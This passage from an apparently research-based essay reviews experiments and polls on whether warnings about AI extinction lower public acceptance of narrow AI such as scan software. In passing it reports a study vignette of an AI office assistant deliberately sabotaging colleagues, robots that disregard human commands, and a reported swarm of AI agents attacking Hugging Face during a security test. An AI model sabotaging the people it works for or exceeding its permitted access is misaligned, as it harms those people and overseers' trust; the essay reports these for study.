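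*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* was the earliest of these experiments and used the most direct statement about extinction. It surveyed 1,936 Americans from 17 to 27 March 2020. All participants read a definition of AI. Some also read that AI "brings many dangers, will disrupt lives, and could spell the end of humanity", some read that it could solve many of the world's problems, and some read both. All participants then said how much they supported developing AI, funding it publicly and banning it.

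On a scale from 0 to 4, average support was 2.41 among the 490 people who read the warning and 2.50 among the 469 who read only the definition, a difference that was not significant. Later accounts sometimes give the result as 55% support against 58%, but the article reports averages. The figures are compatible with anything from a modest fall of 0.21 to a rise of 0.03. The researchers could show that people who read the hopeful sentence, with an average of 2.59, were more supportive than people who read the warning.

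Some of the texts also came with pictures of Amazon's and Apple's voice assistants, two friendly household robots, or villains from the *Terminator* and *Avengers* films. The pictures made no difference on average, but their effect depended on the text (p = .01). Support was lowest (2.22) when the sentence about the end of humanity came with the film villains, and highest (2.70) when the hopeful sentence came with the voice assistants.

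That half-point gap probably overstates the effect, because it compares the highest and lowest of 16 groups with about 120 people in each. Chance would typically separate the extremes by about 0.3 points. Still, the words and pictures matched most closely in these two groups, and other research on climate messages has found that matching pictures can strengthen a text. A picture of a killer robot may add to the effect of a newspaper story about AI only when the story is already alarming.

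A longer text changed opinion much more. In May 2024, researchers gave 877 Americans a 405-word mock news article about the risks of AI. Another 829 read an article of similar length about its benefits, and a control group of 1,330 read only a one-sentence definition. The negative article mostly described present dangers, such as serious errors, surveillance, unfeeling robots and students who never learn to write. Hou and colleagues cite this experiment as a reason to expect alarming articles to work.

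On seven-point scales, the negative article lowered people's expectations of what AI would do for jobs, health care, public safety, education and quality of life by an average of 0.80 points. It lowered support for developing AI by 0.67 and raised support for federal regulation by 0.21. The positive article raised expectations by 0.40 and support for development by 0.24, so the negative article's effects on those two measures were two to three times as large.

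The article criticised AI in health care, schools and policing directly, so the result is not spillover, even though health care was one of the five subjects. The result does show how large an effect a single article can have. The sentence about the end of humanity produced a far smaller change in 2020, but the two messages differed in length and content, and ChatGPT was released between them, so it is unclear which difference mattered.

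The negative article also affected opinions on subjects it didn't cover. It increased support for the precautionary principle, the view that a possibly harmful technology should be held back until its risks are understood, by 0.31, and lowered what the researchers call trust in science by 0.22. The positive article had no significant effect on either. If bad news about AI can lower trust in science as a whole, it could presumably also lower trust in scan software.

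But the question about science was whether it can overcome almost any problem or replaces old problems with new ones. Someone could choose the second answer and still trust a vaccine. People had also just read about a technology that solves problems and creates new ones, so many were probably still thinking about AI when they answered.

Three flaws make the exact figures less reliable:

- The researchers removed people who spent less than 30 seconds on the article. The control group had no article to hurry through, so the comparison sets patient readers against a mixture of patient and impatient people. Nobody reads 405 words properly in 30 seconds, so the rule was sensible in itself. But it could create a difference between the groups even if the article had no effect.
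- The three groups add up to 3,036 people, 129 fewer than the 3,165 in the stated sample. The control group is also about one and a half times the size of each of the others. If the researchers had aimed for equal groups, that would mean they lost more than a third of the people who were supposed to read an article.
- The text gives the same coefficients, 0.24 and −0.67, both for support for AI's development and for whether its benefits outweigh its risks. Two different questions could produce one matching figure by coincidence, but two matching figures with identical p-values look like a copying error.

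Anyone quoting the −0.67 should first check it against the full tables in the paper's supplement. The −0.80 for expected effects doesn't have that problem. Comparing the two articles is safer, because the 30-second rule applied to both groups of readers. Their expectations differed by 1.20 points, which leaves little doubt that what people read mattered, but the comparison can't show how much of that gap came from the alarming article.

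The energy experiment handled hurried participants better. Brodeur and colleagues removed the fastest 5% from every group, including the control group.

### Forecasts of machines smarter than people

A warning that strong AI could kill everyone also implies that strong AI is coming, and that forecast may have an effect of its own. In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, Myers and Everett (2026) tested the forecast's effect in a pilot study with 331 people in Britain. Half read that experts expected AI to become far more intelligent than any human, perhaps soon. The other half read that experts thought AI could never become smart in the way humans are. Neither text mentioned any threat.

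| Rating of near-term AI (1 to 7) | "Never as smart as us" | "Smarter than us" |
|---|---|---|
| Danger to us | 4.05 | 5.08 |
| Trustworthiness | 3.26 | 3.80 |
| Sharing human moral values | 2.57 | 3.20 |

People who expected a very intelligent AI thought it more dangerous, by 0.70 standard deviations, but they also trusted it more, by 0.40. A chief executive's warning about his own company's technology could have both effects, which would push acceptance of narrow AI in opposite directions. The higher trust gives some support to the view that alarm can act as advertising, although the researchers asked about trust, not about buying.

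The study had no neutral group, so it cannot show whether the confident forecast raised trust or the dismissive text lowered it. The dismissive text told people that chatbots only repeat words without understanding them, which could put anyone off. The questions were also about "near-term AI", which readers of the confident forecast had good reason to take as the superhuman machine they had just read about. The experiment therefore shows that a forecast of strong AI makes people fear strong AI, even without a warning, but it does not show how such a forecast affects their view of scan software.

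In a second pilot study, the same researchers told 374 people about an imaginary system called OmegaAI, whose developers hoped it would help design vaccines. Half read that independent experts had tested it and found a promising vaccine. The others read that its answers made almost no biological sense. The successful system got a higher trust rating than the failed one (4.63 against 3.10). Its danger rating was slightly lower (4.07 against 4.39), but the evidence for that difference is weak.

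People saw more intelligent AI as more dangerous in the first study, but probably not in the second. One reason may be that people in the second study had a job in mind and could picture the good the machine would do. Another may be that a system which confidently invents vaccines is dangerous too. The studies also differed in other ways, including whether people rated AI in general or one named system, so the comparison only suggests an explanation. If picturing a job is the reason, people will fear powerful AI more when it is described in the abstract, as it is in most warnings, than when the same power is applied to an illness.

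### Fear of extinction and concern about present harms

Warnings about strong AI make people slightly more afraid of strong AI, which is the step before any spillover to narrow AI. In Hoes and Gilardi's first experiment, with 3,000 Americans in February 2024, five headlines about existential risk raised the rating of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 on a five-point scale. In their third, with 4,800 Americans that June, the rise was 0.25. They also asked the question on a ten-point scale in the third experiment, and the rise was 0.31, which was no longer significant after they corrected for the number of tests.

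The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the stories about extinction, present harms and benefits would differ in content but not in tone. This makes the groups easier to compare, but the headlines were probably calmer than the ones that worry critics. People in every group still thought existential risks were less likely than present harms. That fits with the message test in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), in which existential risk mobilised the 1,063 respondents less than any other theme.

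Spending more time on the subject seems to move people further. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports on a survey of people at a Harvard event in March 2026. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave a 13-minute talk, then took questions from the audience and counterarguments from Greg Kestin, a physicist. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after, the average estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent loss of human power rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

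Most of them, 61%, gave the same answer both times. People new to the subject were the most likely to change. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it. The newcomers' answers are relevant to concerns about the effect on the general public, since most of the public is closer to that group. But people who knew little about AI and still chose to spend an evening on a book with that title are not typical newcomers.

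The survey has other weaknesses. It had no control group, Soares helped write the report on his own event, and the 40 people who answered only the first survey may have included some who left unimpressed. It also had no questions about AI that people might use themselves. The audience put the risk of extinction at more than one in two, so it would have been a good group to ask about scan software. If fear of strong AI spreads to narrow AI, it should show up in a group like this.

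Surveys repeated over time do not isolate the effect of warnings. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) found that acceptance of AI had fallen in five of seven specific uses, but it compared responses at two dates, not responses to different messages, so the fall could have many causes besides warnings.

The claim that talk of extinction distracts people from AI's present harms has had a much better test. In the second experiment by Hoes and Gilardi, with 3,000 people in Britain and the United States, those who had read the extinction headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 lower on a ten-point scale. That would suggest some distraction, but the result was just short of significance after correction. They also rated those harms as more likely, by 0.36, which would suggest the opposite, though this result was further from significance.

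The researchers ran the third experiment, with 4,800 people, partly to settle such questions. The extinction headlines raised ratings of present harms by 0.11 points out of ten for impact, 0.07 for likelihood and 0.14 for AI's capability to cause them, but none of these changes is distinguishable from zero. Working back from the reported p-values rules out a drop of more than about 0.2 points in any of the three ratings.

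## Whether people judge all AI by one system

Fear of strong AI could spread to scan software if people group both together as "AI" and let news about one kind change their view of the others. Psychologists and computer scientists have tested whether people do this, though mostly with stories of AI failing or behaving badly, not with warnings about the future.

### Seeing machines as all alike

The more alike people think a group's members are, the more they infer about the group from one member. Psychologists use the term outgroup homogeneity for the tendency to see members of other groups as alike. A football fan may know that her own club's supporters are varied and still think the rival club's supporters are all the same.

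These researchers use "algorithm" for any software that makes decisions. Because no human is an algorithm, people may see algorithms as an outgroup. If they do, an algorithm's mistake should count against other algorithms more than a clerk's mistake counts against other clerks, because people will attribute the algorithm's mistake to algorithms in general and the clerk's only to that clerk.

Judging other AI by one system is sometimes sensible, because every copy of a program has the same faults and one general-purpose model can run inside hundreds of products. It is a mistake to assume that programs different people built for different jobs also share faults.

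### A failed benefits program

The best-known evidence is *Algorithmic Transference* by Longoni, Cian and Kyung, which reports 13 preregistered studies with 3,724 people. It came out in October 2022, a few weeks before ChatGPT.

In the first study, 205 people read a news story about Tammy Dobbs, an Arkansas woman with cerebral palsy whose home care the state had cut from 56 hours a week to 32. Half read that an algorithm had made the decision, which was true, and half read that a person had. The first group then rated how likely another algorithm, used by Kentucky, was to get such calculations wrong, and the second group rated another person working for Kentucky. The average rating, on a scale from 1 to 7, was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person. The gap was about the same in a nationally representative sample and among people who worked in technology. Longoni and colleagues use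 the term "algorithmic transference" for this tendency to generalize more from an algorithm's mistake than from a person's.

They also tested the explanation in a study of 502 people, who rated algorithms as more alike (5.60 out of 7) than people doing the same work (4.46). Statistically, that difference accounted for 0.48 of the 0.67-point gap in expected failures. But participants rated the likeness after predicting the second failure, so some may have called algorithms alike to justify their prediction.

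In three of the studies, participants also said whether they would apply for a public service if their own state used an algorithm, or a person, to run it.

| Service | Extra reluctance to apply when an algorithm decides (7-point scale) | Part explained by expecting it to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Disability benefits | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| Benefits for poor families | 1.04 | 0.31 |
| Handling of consumer complaints | 0.80 | 0.19 |

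Although the extra reluctance looks like spillover, in which a worse opinion of one system makes people less willing to use another, the expectation of failure explained less than a third of that reluctance. Much of the rest may be a dislike of having a machine decide, which people could feel without reading about any failure.

A more serious weakness is that everyone in these studies read about a failure. Without a group that read nothing, or read about an algorithm that worked, the studies can't show how much the Arkansas story changed participants' views of Kentucky's software. Participants may have rated it at 5 even without reading the story. The second system also did nearly the same job as the first. Doubting one state's benefits software after another state's has failed is fairly reasonable, and a much smaller leap than doubting a weather forecast for the same reason.

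### An assistant that sabotages its colleagues

In *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2025), some participants read about an office assistant that deliberately downloaded malicious software to have an excuse for falling behind, which disrupted its colleagues' work. A comparison group read about an assistant that downloaded ordinary software and got on with its job. In each group, half the participants read that the assistant was an AI and half that it was human.

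The first experiment, with 720 people, used an unnamed chatbot or personal assistant and asked about chatbot assistants or personal assistants as a group. In the second, with 684 people, the assistant was called Ezal, a name chosen to sound neither very human nor very robotic, and participants rated "AIs, in general" and "humans, in general". The ratings in the table run from 1 to 7 and measure how ready the assistant or group is to do wrong, for example by breaking the law. The last column is the rise for the group divided by the rise for the assistant, a rough measure of how much of the blame carried over.

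| Who misbehaved | Rise for the assistant | Group that people rated | Rise for the group | Share carried over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 1.90 | Chatbot assistants | 1.19 | 63% |
| Human | 2.63 | Human personal assistants | 0.82 | 31% |
| Ezal, an AI | 2.79 | AIs in general | 1.10 | 39% |
| Ezal, a human | 2.88 | Humans in general | 0.10 (not significant) | 3% |

The article's text states that the chatbot's own rating rose more than the human assistant's, but its reported averages show the opposite. The table uses the averages.

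In the first experiment, the rise in group ratings did not differ significantly between chatbots and human assistants. The double standard appeared only in the second, where one AI's misconduct made people think worse of all AIs, but one person's misconduct did not make them think worse of humanity. For both AIs and humans, a smaller share of the judgment carried over from the individual to the group when the group was wider. This suggests that an office chatbot's misconduct might harm the reputation of scan software less than that of other office chatbots, which are more similar to it. But the experiments differed in other ways too, so the width of the group may not be the reason.

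Outgroup homogeneity fits these results, but Manoli and colleagues didn't test it. A simpler possibility is that people have a settled view of how humans behave, having known them all their lives, but not of how AIs behave. They already thought humans quite capable of wrongdoing, at 4.05 even when Ezal had behaved well, so one more wrongdoer would not change their view. AIs started at 2.51 and reached only 3.61 after the sabotage, still below humans. If this explanation is right, the effect should shrink as people gain experience with AIs.

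Ezal's failure is the one in these experiments most like the danger in warnings about strong AI, because the machine pursued its own goals against the people it worked for. The question about "AIs, in general" is less useful, because participants probably answered it with assistants like Ezal in mind. Someone can also suspect AIs of deceit and still see no harm in one that marks shadows on an X-ray.

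### Stupid mistakes and crashes

People also judge one ability of an AI by another. Someone who can't add up a shopping bill probably can't do calculus, so it makes sense to conclude a lot from a person's failure at something easy. An AI's abilities don't follow the human order of difficulty, but the economists Raphael Raux and Bnaya Dreyfuss, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?*, found in laboratory experiments that people judge AI as if they did. People conclude too much from an AI's failures at tasks that humans find easy and from its successes at tasks that humans find hard. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) cites similar earlier work by Papenmeier, in which people thought a model was less accurate when it made errors on tasks described as easy.

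Raux and Dreyfuss also ran a field experiment with an AI that gave parenting advice. Its useless answers reduced trust and use more when they were less like what a person would have expected to hear, although they were no less informative than its other useless answers. A widely shared example of a chatbot failing at something a child could do might therefore hurt AI's reputation more than it should, even without warnings about extinction.

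In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 people use one simulated AI, whose accuracy differed by task, for grammar checking, travel planning and questions about pictures. For every 10 points higher that people rated its accuracy at the end of one task, they began the next expecting it to be 3 to 4 points more accurate. If the same fraction carried over again, those 10 points would raise expectations for the third task by little more than one point.

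Biswas and colleagues hold that a rational user would start afresh with each task. That seems too strict, because checking grammar well is some evidence that a system is well made. But people also changed their estimates only about half as much as the evidence warranted, so a wrong expectation carried over from one task would last for some time in the next. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) likewise found that people expect an AI's different abilities to be correlated, even after seeing evidence that they aren't.

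Those results concern one system with several jobs, so they are most relevant to general-purpose models. *One Bad Apple* (Richardson, Sachin and Schecter, 2024) comes closer to spillover because it looked at unrelated algorithms. According to Biswas and colleagues, people who had seen one algorithm perform badly became less willing to use others. Richardson and colleagues think this happens because a bad experience lowers people's belief that humans and AI can achieve much together. That discouragement could spread between very different uses of AI, but these participants had seen the bad results for themselves.

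Crashes of driverless cars are among the most public failures of narrow AI, and the research on them mostly measures blame. In an experiment by Hong that Manoli and colleagues summarise, 248 people read about accidents involving a self-driving car or a human driver. They blamed the car more, especially when the accident was severe. Longoni and colleagues cite other studies in which people found it more permissible for an automated vehicle than for a driver to harm a pedestrian. Even if researchers agreed about blame, that would not show whether people judge all AI by one system, because a person can blame one company's car for a death without trusting another company's car, or a program that looks for tumours, any less.

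*Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems* (2025) measured trust before and after a car repeatedly made errors in explaining its driving. Afterward, participants felt they understood such cars' decisions less well, but their general trust in driverless cars did not change. So people can notice an AI's mistakes without losing trust in the whole category, at least when nobody gets hurt.

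### Robots that can ignore orders

In *Can we control it?* (Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck, 2017), Americans watched a video of robots doing various tasks. Some learned that the robots were autonomous and could disregard human commands, and others that they could only follow commands. Those who thought the robots were autonomous saw robots in general as more threatening, had more negative attitudes towards them and were more opposed to robotics research.

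Złotowski and colleagues measured two kinds of threat, one to human jobs, safety and resources, and one to people's sense that humans are special. Both helped to explain the opposition, and the first was often the stronger. Of these studies, this one used the message closest to a warning about strong AI, that people might lose control. Opposition to research also matters for spillover through laws and budgets, but it is less informative about products, because someone might want to stop public funding for machines that can ignore orders and still buy a robot vacuum cleaner.

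A companion study suggests that the message's effect depends on how the robot looks. In *The Interactive Effects of Robot Anthropomorphism and Robot Ability on Perceived Threat*, Yogeeswaran, Złotowski and colleagues (2016) showed 311 Americans a four-minute documentary-style film of robots cleaning, driving and looking after old people. The film included an interview with either Geminoid HI-2, a replica of its engineer that has hair, skin and clothes, or NAO, which has a human shape but is obviously a machine. Half the participants heard that the new robots could outperform humans at weightlifting, tennis, chess and problem-solving. The rest heard only that the robots could do these things.

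Among people who saw Geminoid, the claim that robots could outperform humans lowered support for robotics research from 5.94 to 5.12 on a ten-point scale. Among those who saw NAO, support rose from 5.21 to 5.85, which could easily be due to chance. The groups had only 70 to 90 people each and the fall for Geminoid was barely significant (p = .04), so the exact figures deserve little weight. Still, the claim alone did not reliably lower support, which matters for scan software because it has no face or body.

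The effect of autonomy was also weak when the robot was a particular product for the home. In *Robocalypse?* (Stapels and Eyssel, 2021), 163 German students read about VIVA, a robot companion. One version played music and went to its charging station when told to, while the other suggested music and recharged without being told. Students felt more torn about the more autonomous version, but this result was no longer significant after the researchers controlled for each student's enthusiasm for technology. However, even that version was only very mildly independent, far from a robot that ignores orders.

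### From a failure to a forecast

All the experiments except those with robots begin with something an AI got wrong or did wrong. A miscalculation by Arkansas's software is a reason to check Kentucky's, but a scientist's forecast that a future machine might escape human control is not evidence of how accurate either program is. The forecast might still make people uneasy about both, but Longoni and colleagues measured what people inferred, not how uneasy they were.

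It is also unclear which beliefs would carry over from one AI system to another. In the benefits studies, people expected another algorithm to make calculation errors, whereas warnings about strong AI describe a machine that is too competent. If people thought all AI was alike, they might decide that scan software was hard to control, but also that it was brilliant. In Myers and Everett's pilot study, the forecast of superhuman AI was associated with both more fear and more trust. Outgroup homogeneity predicts that a warning about strong AI will affect opinions of scan software, but not whether those opinions will get worse.

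*Once One Fails, All Are Suspect* offers a different explanation. In its four experiments, AI errors again counted against other AI more than human errors counted against other humans. The paper attributes this to a belief that AI is inflexible and cannot learn from its mistakes. If that is right, a story about a chatbot that keeps making the same mistake would easily make people distrust other AI. A warning about superintelligence should not have that effect through this belief, because it describes a machine that learns better than anyone.

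### What weakens the carry-over

Longoni and colleagues told some of the 403 people in one study that different states hire different contractors, whose algorithms have very little in common. Without that note, people rated another state's algorithm at 5.28 for likelihood of failure and another person at 4.39. With it, the gap nearly vanished, at 4.64 and 4.45. This is the best evidence that the effect comes from a belief that algorithms are alike, because a general dislike of algorithms should have persisted despite the note. But participants also read that the algorithms would be hard to group together, which practically gave them the answer. A label naming a different company might reduce the gap much less. It might also mislead people about general-purpose models, because two companies' products can run on the same model.

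How a story assigns fault also affects how people judge other systems. When Longoni and colleagues described one scandal over benefit payments as the failure of an algorithm, a person or a brand, people expected another algorithm to fail (5.14) more than another person (4.46) or another brand (4.21). Participants mostly thought that humans had made the brand's decisions. A crash may therefore hurt the reputation of other AI less if the news blames one company's negligence than if it presents the crash as a failure of AI.

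In another study, 304 people judged a second state's system after the first state's had failed. They rated an algorithm that made the final decision at 5.39 and a person at 4.60, where higher was worse. An algorithm that only helped a person decide got 4.30, no worse than the person alone. Most people who are open to AI reading their scans want a human to review the result, so scan software could be better protected from another system's failure than a fraud detector that blocks a bank card by itself. However, participants read that the first arrangement was "artificial intelligence" and the supervised one "augmented intelligence", so the human may have reassured them, or they may have stopped thinking of the system as AI.

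When a human expert uses AI and fails, people seem to blame the human. In *Evaluative Dynamics of AI Integration and Expert Performance under Epistemic Dependence* (2026), 219 people judged a technician who worked with AI support. The technician's failure lowered trust in the technician on every measure but did not significantly change trust in the AI.

The thermostat experiment by Brodeur and colleagues is the most direct evidence here. A warning lowered people's general opinion of AI but did not put them off the product. When an AI has a specific job, people can judge it separately from AI in general. None of the studies of "robots in general" or "AIs, in general" named a job, so they may overstate the effect on a particular product.

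Knowing about AI did not make people less likely to generalise from one system to others in the studies by Longoni and colleagues. Technology workers generalised as much as everyone else, and scores on a 16-question quiz about AI and algorithms made no difference. Feeling at ease with technology may help more. Among 400 people, only those who scored above 3.17 out of 5 for discomfort with new technology clearly generalised more about algorithms than about humans. The average score was 3.41. The study measured people's comfort but did not change it, so some other difference between them could be responsible.

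The quiz tested textbook knowledge, not the everyday experience that hundreds of millions of people have gained from chatbots since. People might learn from that experience that some systems are better than others, or that one system can be good at some tasks and bad at others. But it also gives them many more failures to generalise from.

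## What people did as alarm grew, 2023 to 2026

An experiment shows how people respond to one message in one sitting, but Americans have been hearing warnings about strong AI since 2023, some of them from people who run AI companies. If that alarm puts people off narrow AI, acceptance of narrow AI should have dropped after the loudest warnings, or at least grown more slowly than it would have otherwise. There is no control group to check this against, because everyone lived through the same news.

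### The warnings

In March 2023 an open letter asked AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful models for six months, and the one-sentence statement on extinction followed in May. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes a scenario in which superhuman AI arrives within a few years and may kill everyone. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book by Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, came out that September.

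The warnings of September 2026 came from inside the AI companies. Jacob Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. He resigned from Anthropic on 8 September, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). In his resignation thread, quoted in Nairametrics' *Anthropic researcher quits, warns AI labs are ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026), he accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence" and denied that his colleagues' fears were a marketing stunt. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, replied that Coxon was right and that the company had no plan yet, according to Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026).

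Four days later Dario Amodei published the essay calling for a slowdown. Singh (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development* that Sam Altman agreed and that Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right".

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two recent reasons for pacing frontier AI development. AI had begun to speed up work on the next generation of AI, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security test. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much about the danger from them. So anyone whose opinion of AI fell in September 2026 may have been reacting to the break-ins rather than to talk of extinction.

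Someone also attacked Altman's home during these years. The attack matters a great deal for the safety of people in the industry, but one person's actions don't show how patients feel about software that reads medical scans.

### Opinion year by year

Pollsters rarely ask the same question about AI for long, as Our World in Data points out, so only a few series cover the whole period. Pew Research Center has repeatedly asked whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned or more excited. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) tracks the share who think AI does more harm than good. YouGov has asked several times how concerned people are that AI will end the human race.

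The most frequent measurements come from an automated survey that the sociologist Jason Jones pays for himself. It asks 11 new people a day whether they support further development of AI (Jones 2026, *Support for AI Development*). Between April 2024 and May 2026, it collected answers from 8,551 people and produced 766 daily averages on a scale from −3 to +3.

| Year | Prominent warnings | Pew: more concerned than excited | Gallup: more harm than good | YouGov: very or somewhat concerned about extinction | Jones: support for AI development |
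|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | | 38% | | | |
| 2023 | Open letter (March), extinction statement (May) | 52% | 40% | 43% (November) | |
| 2024 | | 51% | | 36% (December) | +0.99 (April–May) |
| 2025 | *AI 2027* (April), *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September) | 50% | 31% | 37% (March), 43% (June) | Peak in April |
| 2026 | Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay (September) | 52% (June) | 39% | | +0.46 (May) |

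The YouGov figures come from YouGov (2023), MarketingProfs and YouGov (2025). Every 2026 figure in the table predates the September warnings.

The largest jump, Pew's 14 points, came between the surveys of 2022 and 2023, when millions of people tried ChatGPT for the first time and the open letter and the extinction statement both appeared. Annual surveys can't separate the effects of these events. Worry about extinction fell from 43% to 36% by the end of 2024, while Pew's figure for general concern stayed within two points of 52%. If fear of extinction had been sustaining general concern, that concern should have fallen too.

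Gallup's series fits the critics' view better. The share of people who saw more harm than good in AI fell after 2023 and rose again by 2026, and worry about extinction followed the same pattern. Spillover would produce this pattern, but so would something else that moved both, such as news of AI being good or bad at things people care about.

Pew's steady total also hides opposite movements among people of different ages. These are the shares who were more concerned than excited, as Pew Research Center reports them:

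| Age | 2021 | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 31% | 42% | 55% |
| 30–49 | 34% | 48% | 51% |
| 50–64 | 41% | 59% | 47% |
| 65 and over | 43% | 61% | 59% |

From 2023 to 2026, concern rose by 13 points among the youngest adults and fell by 12 among people aged 50 to 64. Both groups heard the warnings, so a general fear of strong AI can't easily explain the opposite trends unless the youngest adults took the warnings much more seriously.

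### What an interrupted time series can show

The usual tool for this problem is the interrupted time series. Researchers measure something many times before an event and many times after it, then ask whether the line breaks at the event. A common version is:

y = a + b·t + c·D + d·(t − T)·D + error

Here y is support for AI, t is time, and T is the date of the warning. D is 0 before the warning and 1 after it. The number b is the trend before the warning, c is any sudden change in support at the warning, and d is any change in the trend afterwards. If the warning harmed support, c or d would be negative.

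The term b matters most. Suppose support fell by one point a month in both the year before a warning and the year after it. The warning would have changed nothing, so c and d would both be zero. Average support would still be 12 points lower in the second year than in the first, and a newspaper could report that support "collapsed after the warning".

The method also assumes that nothing else happened at the same time as the warning. A second series that the warning should not affect, such as trust in airlines, can help, since a drop in both would suggest a wider change of mood. But it can't separate the effect of the September 2026 warnings from that of the news of the break-ins, because they came at the same time.

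Jones used a program to find the point where the trend in support changed, rather than choosing a date in advance. It put the change at 18 April 2025, with a standard error of 19 days, so the true date could plausibly lie between mid-March and late May. Support rose by about 0.41 points a year before then and fell by about 0.98 points a year afterwards.

*AI 2027* came out during that window, so it is a possible cause. But the decline was well under way before *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* appeared in September 2025, and it had been going on for more than a year when Coxon resigned. Jones calls this analysis speculative, and YouGov's polls suggest that attitudes began to sour earlier. The share of Americans expecting AI to have negative effects on society rose from 34% in December 2024 to 40% in March 2025, before *AI 2027* came out, and to 47% in June.

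Jones writes in his discussion that support fell from +1.5 to +0.5 over 25 months, but his results give +0.99 for the first 30 days. The +1.5 looks like the April 2025 peak, which his two trend lines put at around 1.4 or 1.5, in which case the one-point fall took about 13 months. He also gives his monthly averages a margin of error of about 0.05, which seems too small for 330 people. If individual answers typically differ from the average by about 1.5 points, the margin would be about 0.16. The overall decline of 0.53 is still well outside that larger margin.

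Jones's series can show the direction of opinion over a year, but the effect of one resignation would have to be very large to stand out. With 330 people in the month before a warning and 330 in the month after, a drop would have to be about a third of a point for a researcher to have an 80% chance of detecting it. That is more than half of the decline over two years.

Jones's sample consists of paid volunteers from Prolific, who may like technology more than most people do. His older weekly survey asked a similar question and averaged 0.48 above the neutral point in April 2022. If the change in wording made little difference, support in May 2026 was therefore about the same as before ChatGPT.

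### After September 2026

Quinnipiac's polls give the best comparison of opinion before and after the September warnings because they used the same question three times. In April 2025, 44% of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives. By March 2026, the share was 55% (Birnbaum, 2026, *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm*). At the end of September, after three weeks of news about extinction, it was 53% (Quinnipiac University Poll).

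The big rise came before the resignation and the essay, and no clear rise followed them. They could still have had a harmful effect if opinion had improved over the summer and then dropped back. Annenberg interviewed the same people in spring and summer and found no sign of such an improvement, though it asked about AI's effect on the country, not on daily life. The small rise in negative answers between the August and September Reuters/Ipsos polls could be chance.

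Fear that AI will end humanity has grown among liberals but not among conservatives. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals who are concerned rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. Jones found a related split, with Republicans' support for AI development overtaking Democrats' in December 2024, just after Republicans won the presidency and both houses of Congress. President Trump has called the warnings a "hoax", according to The Pulse of NH. People seem to interpret the same warnings through their politics, and a national average doesn't show this.

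The movement of 2026 could also be smaller than the headlines suggest. In an April 2026 YouGov poll, 31% of respondents expected AI to have positive effects on society, up from 26% in June 2025.

### Other reasons for the backlash

Many Americans turned against AI between early 2025 and mid-2026. Anything that caused this shift must itself have changed at about the right time, which rules out or at least weakens some explanations.

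Worry about jobs is the strongest rival explanation for why people soured on AI. In Quinnipiac polls, the share who thought AI would reduce the number of jobs rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026, and the share who saw more harm than good rose over the same period. Pew found that the belief about jobs also became more common, rising from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026. It rose 12 points among adults under 30, the age group that soured most, and five among people over 65. In CBS News's September poll, people who expected AI to take jobs were also more pessimistic about other aspects of it. But the pessimism could come first, since someone who already dislikes AI will readily believe that it destroys jobs.

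Earlier in 2026, Amodei forecast an "unusually painful" disruption of the job market. The forecast may have added to this fear, but it was not a warning about strong AI.

**Electricity and water.** Jones asked people to explain their answers, and 5,965 did. The odds that an explanation mentioned water or electricity rose about 6.5-fold each year, which would turn a 1% share into about 6% a year later. Concern about AI's effect on the environment also grew over the year to September, according to an AP-NORC poll in PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026).

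Distrust of companies is widespread but has not grown enough to explain much. Gallup found that trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 31% in 2025 to 27% in 2026, but stayed above its levels in 2023 and 2024. Among adults under 30, though, the share with no trust at all rose from 29% to 41%.

**Low-quality content and harm to users.** These are harder to weigh because pollsters have mostly asked about related worries such as misinformation or dependence. The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs and their independent* describes a survey of 51,993 Americans that YouGov ran for Anthropic in late 2025. Of those surveyed, 52% worried about misinformation and 56% about losing the ability to think for themselves. Only about one in five of those who feared such dependence said they would struggle if AI disappeared tomorrow, so many were presumably worried about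 other people or their children.

In the same survey, 64% feared job losses, while AI going rogue and destroying civilisation came last, at 27%. Anthropic had no obvious interest in that result, because although it sells AI, its staff talk about rogue AI more than any other company's. The survey ended nine months before Coxon resigned, but it is still good evidence about the backlash, most of which had happened by then or followed in the next few months.

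Extinction warnings could still be one cause among several. Worry about extinction rose in the first half of 2025, while general opinion was getting worse. But jobs and electricity fit the timing at least as well, and far more people name them as their reason.

### Data centres

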